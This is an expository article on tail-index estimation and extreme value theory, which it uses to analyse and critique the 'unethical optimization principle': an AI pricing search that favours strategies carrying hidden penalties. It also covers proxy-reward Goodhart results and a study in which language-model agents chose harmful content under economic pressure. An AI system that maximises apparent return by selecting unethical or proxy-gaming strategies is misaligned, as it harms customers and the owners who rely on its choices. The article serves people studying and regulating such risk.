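# Fat-tailed payoffs and tail-index estimation as a test of optimisation risk

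## Fat tails, tail indices and the best of many draws

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a set of data. Hydrologists use it for floods, and insurers use it for very large claims. It also applies to any system that searches through many options and keeps the one with the highest score, because that score is an extreme value. Software that sets insurance prices may compare millions of pricing rules in this way. The practical question before the search begins is what its owner can learn from a random sample of scored options about the option the search will pick.

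The strategy space is the set of options a search can choose from, and the payoff is the score it maximises, such as a return or a reward. The payoff may differ from what a strategy is really worth. The distribution of payoffs is defined only if the space has a rule (mathematicians call it a measure) that fixes how often each option turns up in random sampling. In *An unethical optimization principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020) advised owners and regulators to sample the space, check whether the payoffs are fat-tailed and, if they are, estimate the tail index. Both "fat-tailed" and "tail index" have more than one meaning in the literature.

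### Power laws, the tail index and the moments

Let X be the payoff of a strategy drawn at random. The tail function of X, Pr(X > x), is the probability that the payoff exceeds x. A tail is thin if this probability falls exponentially or faster as x grows. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the probability is e^(−x), so each extra unit of payoff divides it by about 2.7. For a normal distribution, it falls faster still.

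A fat tail falls like a power of x:

Pr(X > x) ≈ x^(−ν)

The power ν is the tail index, and a smaller ν means a fatter tail. Under a power law, doubling the payoff divides the probability by 2^ν, whatever the starting payoff. With ν = 3, a payoff above 20 is eight times rarer than one above 10, and a payoff above 2,000 is eight times rarer than one above 1,000. The full definition allows a correction factor, Pr(X > x) = x^(−ν) L(x), where L is "slowly varying", meaning that L(tx)/L(t) tends to 1 as t grows, for every fixed x > 0. L can be a constant or a logarithm, for example. The simplest case is the Pareto distribution, where Pr(X > x) is exactly x^(−ν) above x = 1. Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom also has tail index ν, and the Cauchy distribution is Student's t with ν = 1.

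Extreme value theory works more naturally with the reciprocal, ξ = 1/ν, called the "shape parameter", but "tail index" can mean either ν or ξ. Bodik and Thams (2026), in *Extreme proxies for causal identification*, use it for the power, which they write α, as many papers do. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, uses it for ξ. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, call ξ the "extreme value index", and Beale and colleagues use "tail index" for both ν and ξ in the same paper. The difference matters because a payoff with a tail index of 0.5 has an infinite mean if the index is ν, but a finite mean and infinite variance if the index is ξ, since ν is then 2.

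Those statements about means and variances follow from a short calculation. The k-th moment of X is the average of X^k. For a Pareto distribution it is the integral of x^k · ν x^(−ν−1) from 1 to infinity, which equals ν/(ν − k) when k is below ν and diverges otherwise. So a finite mean needs ν above 1 and a finite variance needs ν above 2. With ν = 3 the mean is 1.5 and the variance 0.75, but the third moment, which statisticians use to measure skewness, is infinite. (With a slowly varying factor in the tail, the borderline case k = ν can go either way.)

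Some real data have tails this heavy. Albrecher and Beirlant show marine liability claims for which the estimate of ξ runs between 0.8 and 1.1, so ν lies between roughly 0.9 and 1.25. The variance is infinite and it is doubtful whether the mean exists. The problem is easy to miss because any actual sample still has a finite average. Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, suggest taking random numbers U between 0 and 1 and computing 1/U. The results follow a Pareto distribution with ν = 1, and their running average tends to climb as more numbers are added, as if the data had a trend. For ν between 1 and 2, the sample average does converge to the mean, contrary to what they write, because the law of large numbers requires only a finite mean. But the convergence is slow, and the usual standard error does not reliably show how far off the average is, because it assumes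 a finite variance.

### Fat-tailed and heavy-tailed

"Heavy-tailed" is a broader term than "fat-tailed". Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, define a distribution as heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential, meaning that for every rate μ > 0, the ratio of Pr(X > x) to e^(−μx) is unbounded as x grows. Equivalently, the average of e^(sX) is infinite for every s > 0. All fat-tailed distributions meet this definition, but so do some others, including the lognormal, which causes most of the confusion between the two terms.

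A variable is lognormal when its logarithm is normal. If the logarithm has mean m and standard deviation s, the k-th moment is e^(km + k²s²/2), which is finite for every k, so the lognormal tail falls faster than any power of x. It also falls more slowly than any exponential, so the lognormal is heavy-tailed but not fat-tailed, at least in the narrow sense of "fat". In Corral's classification, fat-tailed distributions are a subset of subexponential distributions, which are a subset of long-tailed distributions, which are a subset of heavy-tailed distributions. The lognormal belongs to all of these classes except the first. A distribution is subexponential if, when the sum of two independent draws is very large, it is almost always because one draw is very large and the other contributes very little.

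Authors disagree about whether the lognormal is heavy-tailed. Sargent and Stachurski's textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) counts every lognormal as heavy-tailed. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, reserves "heavy tailed" for power laws and classes the lognormal as "medium tailed", along with the normal and the exponential. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) draws the main boundary at the subexponential class, which puts the lognormal on the heavier-tailed side. His earlier paper *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) argues that the lognormal is neither thin-tailed nor fat-tailed, because it behaves much like a normal when s is small and much like a Cauchy when s is large.

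Where the line between fat and thin tails is drawn also affects results about optimisation. Beale and colleagues separate power-law payoffs from all others, so they group the lognormal with the normal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which studies language models trained to score well on a learned reward, separates heavy-tailed errors in that reward from light-tailed ones, and so groups the lognormal with the Pareto. A conclusion from one paper therefore can't be applied to the other just because both discuss tails.

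Data may not settle whether a quantity has a power-law or a lognormal tail. Cirillo and Taleb described the death tolls of 72 historical epidemics as extremely fat-tailed. Corral refitted the same figures and found that a power law with ν of about 0.34 described the epidemics above 33,000 deaths acceptably, while a lognormal cut off below 1,000 deaths described all 72 at least as well. The two curves nearly coincide on a graph, although only the power law has an infinite mean. They are hard to tell apart because a lognormal with a large s resembles a power law whose exponent rises very slowly. With Corral's fitted values, the local exponent of the lognormal tail rises from about 0.2 at 33,000 deaths to about 0.7 at 138 million, the toll of the Black Death, and a few dozen scattered points are not enough to distinguish that rise from a constant exponent.

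### Two limit theorems

Suppose a search makes N independent draws of X and keeps the largest, M. M is at most w exactly when every draw is at most w, so Pr(M ≤ w) = F(w)^N, where F(w) = Pr(X ≤ w). For a fixed w, this shrinks to zero as N grows, unless w is at or above the upper limit of X. To see a stable pattern, we have to shift or stretch the scale as N grows. Three cases show what then happens.

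If payoffs are exponential and w = ln N + z, the probability that the best of N draws is at most w is (1 − e^(−z)/N)^N. As N grows, this tends to exp(−e^(−z)), the Gumbel distribution. If payoffs are Pareto and w = N^(1/ν) · z with z > 0, the probability is (1 − z^(−ν)/N)^N, which tends to exp(−z^(−ν)), the Fréchet distribution. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1 and w = 1 + z/N with z negative, the probability tends to e^z, a member of the Weibull family exp(−|z|^a) with a = 1.

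The Fisher–Tippett theorem, which dates from 1928, rules out anything else. If the maximum of independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down to a non-trivial limit at all, the limit is one of these three types. A single formula covers them:

Pr(rescaled maximum ≤ z) → exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ))

with exp(−e^(−z)) as the case ξ = 0. Positive ξ gives the Fréchet type, zero the Gumbel type and negative ξ the Weibull type, where payoffs have an upper limit. McNeil also reports a result that Gnedenko proved in 1943: the maximum has a Fréchet limit if and only if the tail is a power law times a slowly varying factor, with ν = 1/ξ. So "fat-tailed", "ξ above zero" and "Fréchet limit" are three names for one property. The lognormal has a Gumbel limit and ξ = 0, the same as the normal.

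Beale and colleagues state a condition that often gives ξ directly. Let f be the probability density and r(x) = Pr(X > x)/f(x). If the slope of r approaches a constant far out in the tail, that constant is ξ. The exponential has r(x) = 1 and slope 0, and the Pareto has r(x) = x/ν and slope 1/ν. For a lognormal with s = 1, the slope goes to zero slowly. It is still about 0.21 at the level that one draw in a thousand exceeds, and about 0.16 at the one-in-a-million level. That part of the tail looks very like a power law with ν between 4 and 7. More careful estimation would not remove this resemblance, because it is a property of the distribution.

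The second theorem concerns everything above a high level and not just the single largest value. Fix a threshold u, the level above which data count as the tail. The observations above it are the exceedances, and the amount y by which one of them overshoots is the excess. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers the same distributions as the first theorem. As u rises towards the upper end of the distribution, the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution:

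Pr(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0. Here σ is a scale that may change with u, and ξ is the same number as in the limit for maxima. That shared ξ is what makes a sample useful in advance of a search. A few hundred exceedances in a modest sample carry information about ξ, and ξ governs how the maximum of a far larger set of draws will behave. How to choose u and fit the formula is a matter of estimation, and not an easy one.

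For the Pareto the formula is exact, with ξ = 1/ν and σ = u/ν. When ν is above 1, the average excess over u is u/(ν − 1), which is proportional to the threshold. With ν = 2, payoffs above 100 exceed it by 100 on average. For an exponential with mean 1 the average excess is 1 at every threshold, and for a normal it shrinks as the threshold rises. Cooke and colleagues illustrate the contrast with heights and hurricanes. If the tallest person you know is 2 metres, the next taller person you meet might be 2.1 metres. The costliest American hurricane before 2005 was Andrew, which did $41.5 billion of damage. Katrina then broke the record with $91 billion.

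Both theorems describe limits, but real payoffs are bounded. Insurance losses, for example, cannot exceed the value of the buildings or the limit of the policy. Albrecher and Beirlant show that German flood losses from 1980 to 2013 follow a power law at first but depart from it among the 15 largest values, with an estimated ceiling of 0.28% of the value of the building stock. Strictly, a power law cut off at a fixed ceiling has ξ = −1, and one that gives way to an exponential decline has ξ = 0. Calling a payoff fat-tailed is therefore a claim about a range of values, and the useful question is whether the power law holds over the range that the search will reach.

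### The largest of a million draws

A convenient measure of how high a search of N draws reaches is the level m that one draw in N exceeds on average, so that N · Pr(X > m) = 1. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026) call this level the typical value of the maximum in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*. For the exponential, N · e^(−m) = 1 gives m = ln N, and for the Pareto, N · m^(−ν) = 1 gives m = N^(1/ν). The normal has no such simple solution. The usual approximation, √(2 ln N) standard deviations, gives 5.3 for a million draws, and a more accurate formula that Hansen (2020) derives in *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* gives 4.8.

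| Payoff distribution | Typical largest of N draws | N = 1,000 | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | 1 − 1/N | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | roughly √(2 ln N) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | ln N | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Lognormal, m = 0, s = 1 | roughly e^√(2 ln N) | 22 | 116 | 403 |
| Pareto, ν = 3 | N^(1/3) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
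| Pareto, ν = 2 | N^(1/2) | 32 | 1,000 | 31,600 |

The best of a million draws is about 5 for the normal, about 14 for the exponential, 100 for the Pareto with ν = 3 and 1,000 for the Pareto with ν = 2. These values are in effect in different units, so it is safer to compare how each maximum grows. Doubling a search of a million draws adds about 0.14 to the normal maximum and 0.7 to the exponential one. It multiplies the Pareto maximum by 1.26 when ν = 3 and by 1.41 when ν = 2, and these factors are the same for a search of any size.

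In the lognormal row, the maximum grows by a factor of about 5 from a thousand draws to a million, and by about 3.5 from a million to a billion, while the Pareto with ν = 3 gains a factor of 10 each time. The lognormal's growth is slowing down, as it must for a distribution with ξ = 0. But its maximum is still the larger of the two at a million draws, so the difference between heavy and fat tails is fully visible only in searches much larger than most samples.

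The table also shows that an error in ν matters more for larger searches. Mistaking ν = 3 for ν = 2 changes the predicted maximum by a factor of about 3 at a thousand draws, 10 at a million and 32 at a billion.

The types also differ in how far the maximum spreads around its typical value. In nine searches out of ten, the best of a million normal draws lies between about 4.5 and 5.3. For the exponential the range is 12.7 to 16.8. For the Pareto it is roughly 69 to 270 with ν = 3, and 580 to 4,400 with ν = 2. As N grows, the spread of the maximum shrinks towards zero for the normal, stays the same for the exponential and grows in proportion to the maximum for the Pareto. Two searches of the same fat-tailed space can therefore return winners with very different payoffs.

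The winner's lead over the runner-up behaves similarly. Cooke and colleagues tabulate the probability that the largest value is at least twice the second largest. For normal data it is 0.23 with 10 observations, 0.01 with 50 and 0.002 with 100. For a Pareto with ν = 1 it is one half, whatever the number of observations. For any Pareto it is 2^(−ν), because the largest value, given the second largest, follows a Pareto with the same ν that starts at the second-largest value. With ν = 2, the best strategy therefore scores at least twice as high as the runner-up in one search out of four. In a thin-tailed space, many strategies score almost as well as the best one, so a small systematic advantage can decide which of them comes first.

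The distribution of the maximum approaches its limit almost at once for Pareto draws, but slowly for normal draws. Hansen simulated ten million sets of 100 and of 1,000 normal draws, and the maxima still departed visibly from the Gumbel curve, though less so for the larger sets. Majumdar, Pal and Schehr warn in their review, *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (2019), that convergence is generally so slow that the limiting forms are very hard to see in simulations and experiments.

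These results hold for independent draws, but neighbouring strategies often have similar payoffs. Pruszczyk and Schehr explain that when the correlation decays quickly, one can divide the sequence of draws into blocks about as long as the correlation lasts and treat the block maxima as independent. A million draws in blocks of 100 then count as roughly 10,000 independent draws. This lowers the typical maximum from 4.8 to 3.7 for a normal payoff, and from 1,000 to 100 for a Pareto with ν = 2. If strong correlation persists over the whole sequence, as in a random walk, the three types no longer apply.

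## The original proposal: an AI choosing among pricing strategies

The tail of the payoffs affects what kind of strategy wins a search, as well as how high the winner scores. Beale and colleagues worked this out for a search in which some strategies carry a hidden penalty. Their example is an insurer whose software sets premiums. A strategy is a rule that turns a customer's details into a quote, and the software looks for the rule with the highest apparent return, A. (The return is "risk-adjusted", meaning that it already allows for the risk taken in earning it.)

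In early 2018 a British newspaper reported that several motor insurers quoted appreciably higher premiums for a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith than for one called John Smith, with all other details identical. A rule that produces such quotes may look profitable and still cost the insurer a great deal later, through fines, lawsuits or lost reputation. If C is that cost, the true return T is

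T = A − C + Q

where Q covers all other errors in the forecast. Strategies with C above zero are "red", or unethical, and those with C = 0 are "green". The search compares values of A only, so it treats the two groups alike. The definition of "unethical" is an economic one. A rule that harms customers but carries no risk of a penalty counts as green.

Let η be the share of red strategies in the space and pU the probability that the strategy with the highest A is red. The unethical odds ratio compares the search with a random pick:

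Υ = [pU/(1 − pU)] ÷ [η/(1 − η)]

If Υ = 1, the search adds no risk. If Υ = 10, the search picks a red strategy about 35% of the time when 5% of the strategy space is red, and about 9% of the time when 1% is red. The "unethical optimization principle" is the claim that Υ exceeds 1 under mild conditions, unless the objective adequately accounts for the penalty.

### Where the red advantage comes from

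The claim depends on Beale and colleagues' assumption that T − Q has the same distribution among red and green strategies. Since A = (T − Q) + C, the average apparent return is then higher for red strategies than for green ones by the average penalty, which they call Δ. Penalties also vary among red strategies, so the standard deviation of red returns is usually larger than that of green returns, by a factor of 1 + γ. If penalties are independent of T − Q, a γ of 0.2 requires penalties whose standard deviation is about two thirds that of green returns. From here on, the model treats a red return as Δ + (1 + γ)Z, where Z has the distribution of a green return.

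The proposal assumes that red strategies are as good as green ones on average, even after the insurer has paid the penalties. This may not hold, because a pricing rule that misuses names may predict claims badly. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tested whether language-model agents choose harmful content under economic pressure. Across pairs of model and test condition, it found a correlation of +0.37 between the share of ethical choices and the return on investment, so the more ethical agents tended to earn more. But the highest return went to a model that had chosen harmful content 38% of the time, and a search for the maximum depends more on the top of the distribution than on the average. Beale and colleagues have a better argument about the top, which is that someone could presumably tweak almost any ethical strategy to make it slightly more profitable and unethical.

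### Why the tail decides

Take a high level w. A search of N strategies finds about Nη · Pr(Δ + (1 + γ)Z > w) red ones above it and about N(1 − η) · Pr(Z > w) green ones. The odds that a strategy above w is red are therefore η/(1 − η) multiplied by

R(w) = Pr(Z > (w − Δ)/(1 + γ)) / Pr(Z > w)

The winner is one of the few strategies near the highest level the search reaches, so Υ is roughly R(w) at that level. As N grows, w rises, so the change in Υ depends on how R(w) changes with w. Beale and colleagues derive their limits from the extreme value distributions, but this ratio gives the same results with less work.

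For Pareto returns, R(w) = (1 + γ)^ν · (w/(w − Δ))^ν. The second factor tends to 1 as w rises, because a fixed shift becomes negligible next to very large returns. The first factor does not depend on w at all. So

Υ → (1 + γ)^ν

and the same limit holds for Student's t.

For exponential returns with mean 1, R(w) = e^((Δ + γw)/(1 + γ)). If γ is positive, R(w) grows without limit as w increases, and the probability of a red winner tends to one. If γ is zero, R(w) equals e^Δ for every w, so a shift of Δ = 0.5 gives Υ = 1.65, however large the search.

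A normal tail falls roughly like e^(−w²/2). With γ = 0, R(w) is about e^(Δw − Δ²/2), which grows without limit for any positive Δ, and it grows faster still when γ is positive. Taking logarithms reduces the lognormal case to the normal one and turns a stretch by 1 + γ into a shift by ln(1 + γ). A positive γ therefore again makes R(w) grow without limit, though slowly when γ is small. The effect of a shift alone vanishes as w grows, because Δ becomes negligible compared with such large lognormal returns.

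In the last case, returns have an upper limit. If the limit is higher for red strategies than for green ones, only red strategies can have returns between the two limits, and a large enough search will find one.

| Green returns | Limit of Υ if Δ > 0 and γ = 0 | Limit of Υ if γ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded above | infinite | infinite |
| Normal | infinite | infinite |
| Exponential, mean 1 | e^Δ | infinite |
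| Lognormal | 1 | infinite |
| Pareto or Student t | 1 | (1 + γ)^ν |

The paper's abstract states that the probability of a red winner tends to one unless returns are fat-tailed. The middle column shows that this claim is too strong for exponential and lognormal returns when red's only advantage is a shift.

A fat tail limits the advantage of red strategies because the largest returns are far apart. If the best green return is twice the next highest, a red strategy with a 20% boost will seldom overtake it.

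The limit can still be large. With ν = 7, Υ tends to 1.4 if γ = 0.05 and to 17 if γ = 0.5. If 10% of the space is red, the winner is red 14% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. A larger ν, meaning a thinner power-law tail, raises Υ for any given γ. A regulator who learns only that returns are fat-tailed therefore knows that Υ is finite, but not whether it is small.

### How large the search has to be

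These are limits for an infinitely large search. For a finite search, Beale and colleagues give a short algorithm that avoids simulating every strategy. Suppose the space contains m red and n green strategies, and F(x) is the probability that a green return is at most x.

1. Draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute M = F⁻¹(U^(1/m)). This has the distribution of the largest of m draws from F.
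2. The best red return is then Δ + (1 + γ)M. The probability that all n green returns fall below it is F(Δ + (1 + γ)M)^n.
3. Average this probability over 100,000 values of U, then repeat with 1 − U in place of U and take the mean of the two results. The pairing cancels some of the random error.

The answer is accurate to three decimal places and takes almost no time to compute, even for a space of a billion strategies. For four distributions, with η = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and Δ = 0, the same calculation gives the following probabilities of a red winner.

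| Green returns | N = 10,000 | N = 1 million | N = 1 billion | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54% | 86% | 99% | 100% |
| Exponential | 34% | 54% | 81% | 100% |
| Lognormal, s = 1 | 18% | 21% | 25% | 100% |
| Pareto, ν = 4 | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |

For normal returns, the limit is a fair guide to a search of a million strategies, but at 10,000 red wins about half the time. Υ rises from about 10 to 56 to nearly 1,000 across the normal row. It grows like a power of N, which agrees with the paper's graph but not with its remark that Υ grows "roughly as log S" (S is the paper's symbol for N). A shift in returns has less effect than a stretch. With Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0, red wins 41% of the time at 10,000 normal strategies and about 55% at a million.

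The lognormal row is harder to reconcile with the proposed test. A lognormal isn't fat-tailed, so the test would class the space as dangerous, which is correct in the limit. But at a billion strategies the risk is only slightly higher than for the Pareto, and it doesn't pass 50% until the search covers something like 10^33 strategies. Student's t with 12 degrees of freedom is fat-tailed, yet its risk tends to 50%, twice the lognormal's risk at a billion strategies. For searches of a realistic size, the value of R(w) at the level they reach is more informative than whether the tail is fat.

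The size of η also matters. If one strategy in a thousand is red, the best of a million normal returns with γ = 0.2 is red about 3% of the time, which is roughly 30 times the rate of a random pick but still unlikely. This contradicts Beale and colleagues' claim that without fat tails the "optimal" strategies are likely to be unethical whatever the value of η.

### Inspecting the top 200

In practice, someone has to inspect a strategy to find out whether it is red, and inspecting all of them would cost too much. Beale and colleagues suggest ranking a sample by apparent return and classifying only the top k by hand. They tested this on simulated returns from normal, t12 and t4 distributions (Student's t with 12 and 4 degrees of freedom). For each setting they generated 10,000 samples of 10,000 strategies, with 10% red, and recorded the colours of the top 200.

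They compared two estimates of pU. The first is the red share of the top 200 returns. The second comes from fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the red and the green excesses over the 201st return, with the same shape ξ for both groups but a separate scale for each, and then simulating which group produces the maximum. They also tested whether the two scales differ, at the 5% significance level. The last column shows how often that test detected a difference.

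| Returns | Δ | γ | Red share of top 200 (%) | Red wins (%) | Estimate from fitted tails (%) | Detection power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 5.9 |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0 | 25.7 | 41.4 | 47.7 | 19.3 |
| Normal | 0 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 54.0 | 57.5 | 46.4 |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 38.6 | 86.8 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| t12 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 12.8 | 5.2 |
| t12 | 0.5 | 0 | 21.3 | 20.4 | 25.4 | 5.4 |
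| t12 | 0 | 0.2 | 18.3 | 33.7 | 37.6 | 20.1 |
| t12 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 32.1 | 50.1 | 58.4 | 33.0 |
| t4 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| t4 | 0.5 | 0 | 15.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| t4 | 0 | 0.2 | 15.7 | 17.9 | 21.0 | 6.8 |
| t4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 22.8 | 20.7 | 24.3 | 5.1 |

For normal returns, the red share of the top 200 badly understates the risk. With γ = 0.2 and Δ = 0, only a fifth of the top 200 are red, but more than half of the winners are. This is because the red advantage keeps growing towards the very top, which is well above the 200th strategy. The fitted tails capture this growth, but they overstate pU by 2 to 8 points in every row. These figures are averages over 10,000 samples. The estimate from any one sample can be far off, and the paper reports that inspecting 500 strategies reduces the variation.

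The t12 rows show that the limiting formula is rough at this size and can err in either direction, even when the tail index is known exactly. With γ = 0.2 and Δ = 0, it predicts a red winner 50% of the time, compared with 34% in the simulation. With a shift alone, it predicts 10%, compared with 20% in the simulation.

For η = 0.1, γ = 0.2 and ν = 4, the paper gives the limiting probability as about 0.15. It should be about 0.19, because 1.2^4 is 2.07 and 0.207/(0.9 + 0.207) is 0.19. The simulated 17.9% is also closer to 0.19.

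Beale and colleagues expect low power in the t4 case because the two groups differ so little. Power is also low for a reason that more data would not fix. For an exact power law, the excesses over u have scale u/ν. Stretching all the red returns by 1 + γ changes neither ν nor this scale. It puts more red strategies above the threshold but leaves the distribution of their excesses the same, so a test that compares the sizes of the excesses can't detect it. A shift of Δ reduces the red scale to (u − Δ)/ν, whereas the paper says that any red advantage increases it. Detecting the advantage requires comparing the red share at the top with the red share in a random sample.

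### The advice to regulators

The first preference of Beale and colleagues is to measure how ethical each strategy is and build that into the objective. Where this is infeasible, they fall back on sampling the space and checking for a fat tail. If there is none, regulators and owners should expect the best-scoring strategies to be unethical. If there is one, they can estimate ν by standard methods, and η from the top k strategies. With p̂ as the red share among those k, the estimator is

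η̂ = p̂ / ((1 − p̂)Υ + p̂)

This is the definition of Υ solved for η, with p̂ in place of pU. The substitution is a problem because Υ describes the single best strategy, while p̂ describes the top k. In the normal case with γ = 0.2 and Δ = 0, the simulation gives Υ = 10.6 and p̂ = 0.20, so the estimator returns 2.3% when the true share is 10%. For t4 returns with the same γ, where R(w) changes little between the 200th strategy and the first, it returns about 8%. The estimate is least reliable where the risk is greatest, and it is too low.

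η̂ also does not help to predict the winner. Putting it back into the formula for pU with the same Υ gives exactly p̂, because Υ cancels, so for prediction η̂ contains no more information than the red share of the top k. Classifying a random sample is a safer way to estimate η itself.

Inspecting the top of the ranking is still useful, whatever the class of the tail. Two hundred strategies picked at random from the simulated spaces would include about 20 red ones. With Δ = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the top 200 include about 77 red strategies for normal returns and 46 for t4 returns. The regulator can learn from each one a specific way the search can go wrong, and these are the red strategies the search is most likely to choose. Beale and colleagues suggest using them to modify the search algorithm.

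The paper advises against placing much faith in the precision of estimates of ν and η, because there are "so many imponderables". The main point, it says, is "to avoid sailing close to the wind". Errors in ν matter particularly because ν is an exponent in the limit of Υ. The calculations also treat strategies as independent draws, but similar pricing rules are not independent.

News coverage of the paper left out the condition about tails. In Axios' *Rooting out AI bias* (2020), Robert MacKay, one of the four authors, said that if something unethical brings an advantage, machine learning is quite likely to find it. In EPFL's *Ethics and AI*, the computer scientist Wendy Hall called the paper "really important" and restated the principle, mentioning its "mild conditions" without saying what they were. Dunning, in *New mathematical principle used to prevent AI from making unethical decisions*,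 quoted a more careful statement from Heather Battey, another author, describing what Υ measures: certain types of commercial AI can significantly amplify the risk relative to a system that picks a strategy arbitrarily.

Nicholas Beale was still presenting the principle in April 2026. In a podcast that accompanies Z/Yen's *Nicholas Beale On The Importance Of Responsible AI* (2026), he traces the problem to optimisers that ignore future downsides and discusses panels of AIs as a remedy. A panel would help only if its members make different mistakes, because AIs that all rank strategies by the same apparent return A will choose the same strategy.

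### When the red tail is fatter than the green

The limit (1 + γ)^ν assumes that red and green returns have the same tail index. An appendix to the paper notes that if the indices differ, the group with the fatter tail wins with probability tending to one. This is because the ratio of the fatter tail to the thinner one grows without limit. For example, if Pr(X > w) is w^(−4) for green returns and w^(−3) for red returns, the ratio of red to green is w.

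Suppose 1% of the strategies are red and the two groups have exactly these tails. A regulator who samples 10,000 strategies will find about five red ones among the top 200. The pooled sample will look like a power law with ν close to 4, so it passes the test for fat tails. Even if the regulator assumes γ = 0.2, the formula predicts a red winner only 2% of the time. The true figures are about 9% for a search of 10,000 strategies, 24% for a million and 68% for a billion. A fat-tailed sample can still falsely reassure the regulator, because nearly all its large values come from the green group. If green returns have the fatter tail instead, the chance of a red winner shrinks to zero as the search grows.

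With enough data, fitting the two groups separately would show the difference. The paper's method instead fits the same ξ to both because ξ is hard to estimate from small samples, and with five red strategies above the threshold, there is no realistic alternative.

Unequal tails also arise naturally in the model. An apparent red return is the sum of T − Q and the penalty C. Suppose T − Q has tail index ν and the penalties are independent of it. If the penalties have a thinner tail, extreme red returns are almost always due to T − Q alone, so the red tail matches the green one and Υ tends to 1. This holds even if the penalties raise the standard deviation by 20%, for which the formula gives Υ = 2.07 when ν = 4. If the penalties have the fatter tail, the red returns inherit it, and the probability that the AI chooses a red strategy tends to one. Υ tends to a finite value above 1 only when the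 two indices are equal, and that value depends on the relative size of the two tails, which cannot be determined from the standard deviations.

It is therefore worth knowing how heavy the tail of the penalties is. Beale and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* list of fines and compensation paid by Western banks, which totals $276 billion across 11 types of misconduct. The second largest type, payment protection insurance, accounts for $62 billion, so the top two make up at least 45% of the total. The distribution is concentrated, but these 11 figures are suggestive at best and cannot establish a tail index.

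El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found a more extreme version of the same effect. In their model a search maximises a measure equal to the true goal plus an error. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but the thickness of its tail varies. As the search becomes more selective, it concentrates on the values of the goal where the error's tail is thickest. If those are the worst values, the harm has no limit. A check of averages and variances would find nothing wrong. (For them, and for Kwa and colleagues, fat tails in the error are the danger, whereas here they limit the damage.)

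Even with equal tails, the regulator needs γ as well as ν, and neither γ nor Δ can be estimated from an unlabelled sample. Beale and colleagues propose estimating them by classifying a second, relatively small subset by hand, but small subsets give imprecise estimates. For example, if returns follow Student's t with ν = 7, the true γ is 0.2, and 200 strategies of each colour are labelled, the 95% interval for γ runs from about −0.04 to 0.44. Since Υ tends to (1 + γ)^7, that interval covers values from 0.8, where the search slightly favours green strategies, to 12.5, while the true value is 3.6. If 10% of the space is red, finding 200 red strategies requires classifying about 2,000 chosen at random.

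## Sampling a strategy space: two million stock-trading strategies

The proposed test starts with a random sample of strategies, but Beale and colleagues don't explain how to draw one. The largest worked examples come from finance. Journals have published hundreds of stock-picking rules that supposedly beat the market, but they rarely publish failures, so the published rules can't be used to estimate how often a rule succeeds by luck. Several groups of economists have therefore mechanically generated thousands or millions of strategies and scored every one.

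### Two million ratios

Chordia, Goyal and Saretto used more than two million strategies in *Anomalies and False Rejections* (2020), and set out the procedure in a 2018 draft, *Anomalies and Multiple Hypothesis Testing*. They took 156 items from the accounts of American companies, such as advertising expense, and computed 2,385,778 "signals" from them. A signal gives each company a number, which can be any of the following: one item, its growth over a year, a ratio of two items or of two growth rates, or a ratio of the form (x₁ − x₂)/x₃. For each signal, they ranked companies every June, bought the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth, with more money in larger companies ("value weighting"). They left out very small companies and shares priced at three dollars or less.

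The strategies' average monthly returns centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.17%. The largest is 1.07% in absolute value, and its sign is unimportant because an investor can swap the two sides of the bet. To judge whether a return is luck, economists divide it by its standard error, which gives the t-statistic. If every strategy were worthless, the t-statistics would roughly follow a standard normal distribution, with 5% of them beyond ±1.96. The space looks like noise on this measure, because about 5% of the t-statistics in the draft are beyond ±1.96 and the most extreme is 5.41, when the most extreme of two million independent normal draws would typically be about 5.1.

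The published paper is less clear-cut. Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, reproduces a table from that paper covering 13,748 of the simpler strategies. In that table, 10.6% of the t-statistics for average returns are beyond ±1.96, and the most extreme is −7.04.

Chordia and colleagues also computed each strategy's "alpha", the part of its return that six well-known influences on share prices do not explain. In the draft, 30% of the t-statistics for alpha are beyond ±1.96, as are 39% of those from a separate set of regressions, which test whether a signal predicts returns across all companies. Chordia and colleagues call both distributions fat-tailed on the basis of the histograms, but the numbers in the draft show only that they are wide. The t-statistics for alpha have a standard deviation of 1.82 and a 99th percentile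 of 4.03. A normal distribution with that standard deviation has a 99th percentile of 4.2 and 28% of its values beyond ±1.96. For the regressions, the 95th percentile is 3.77, compared with 3.70 for the corresponding normal distribution.

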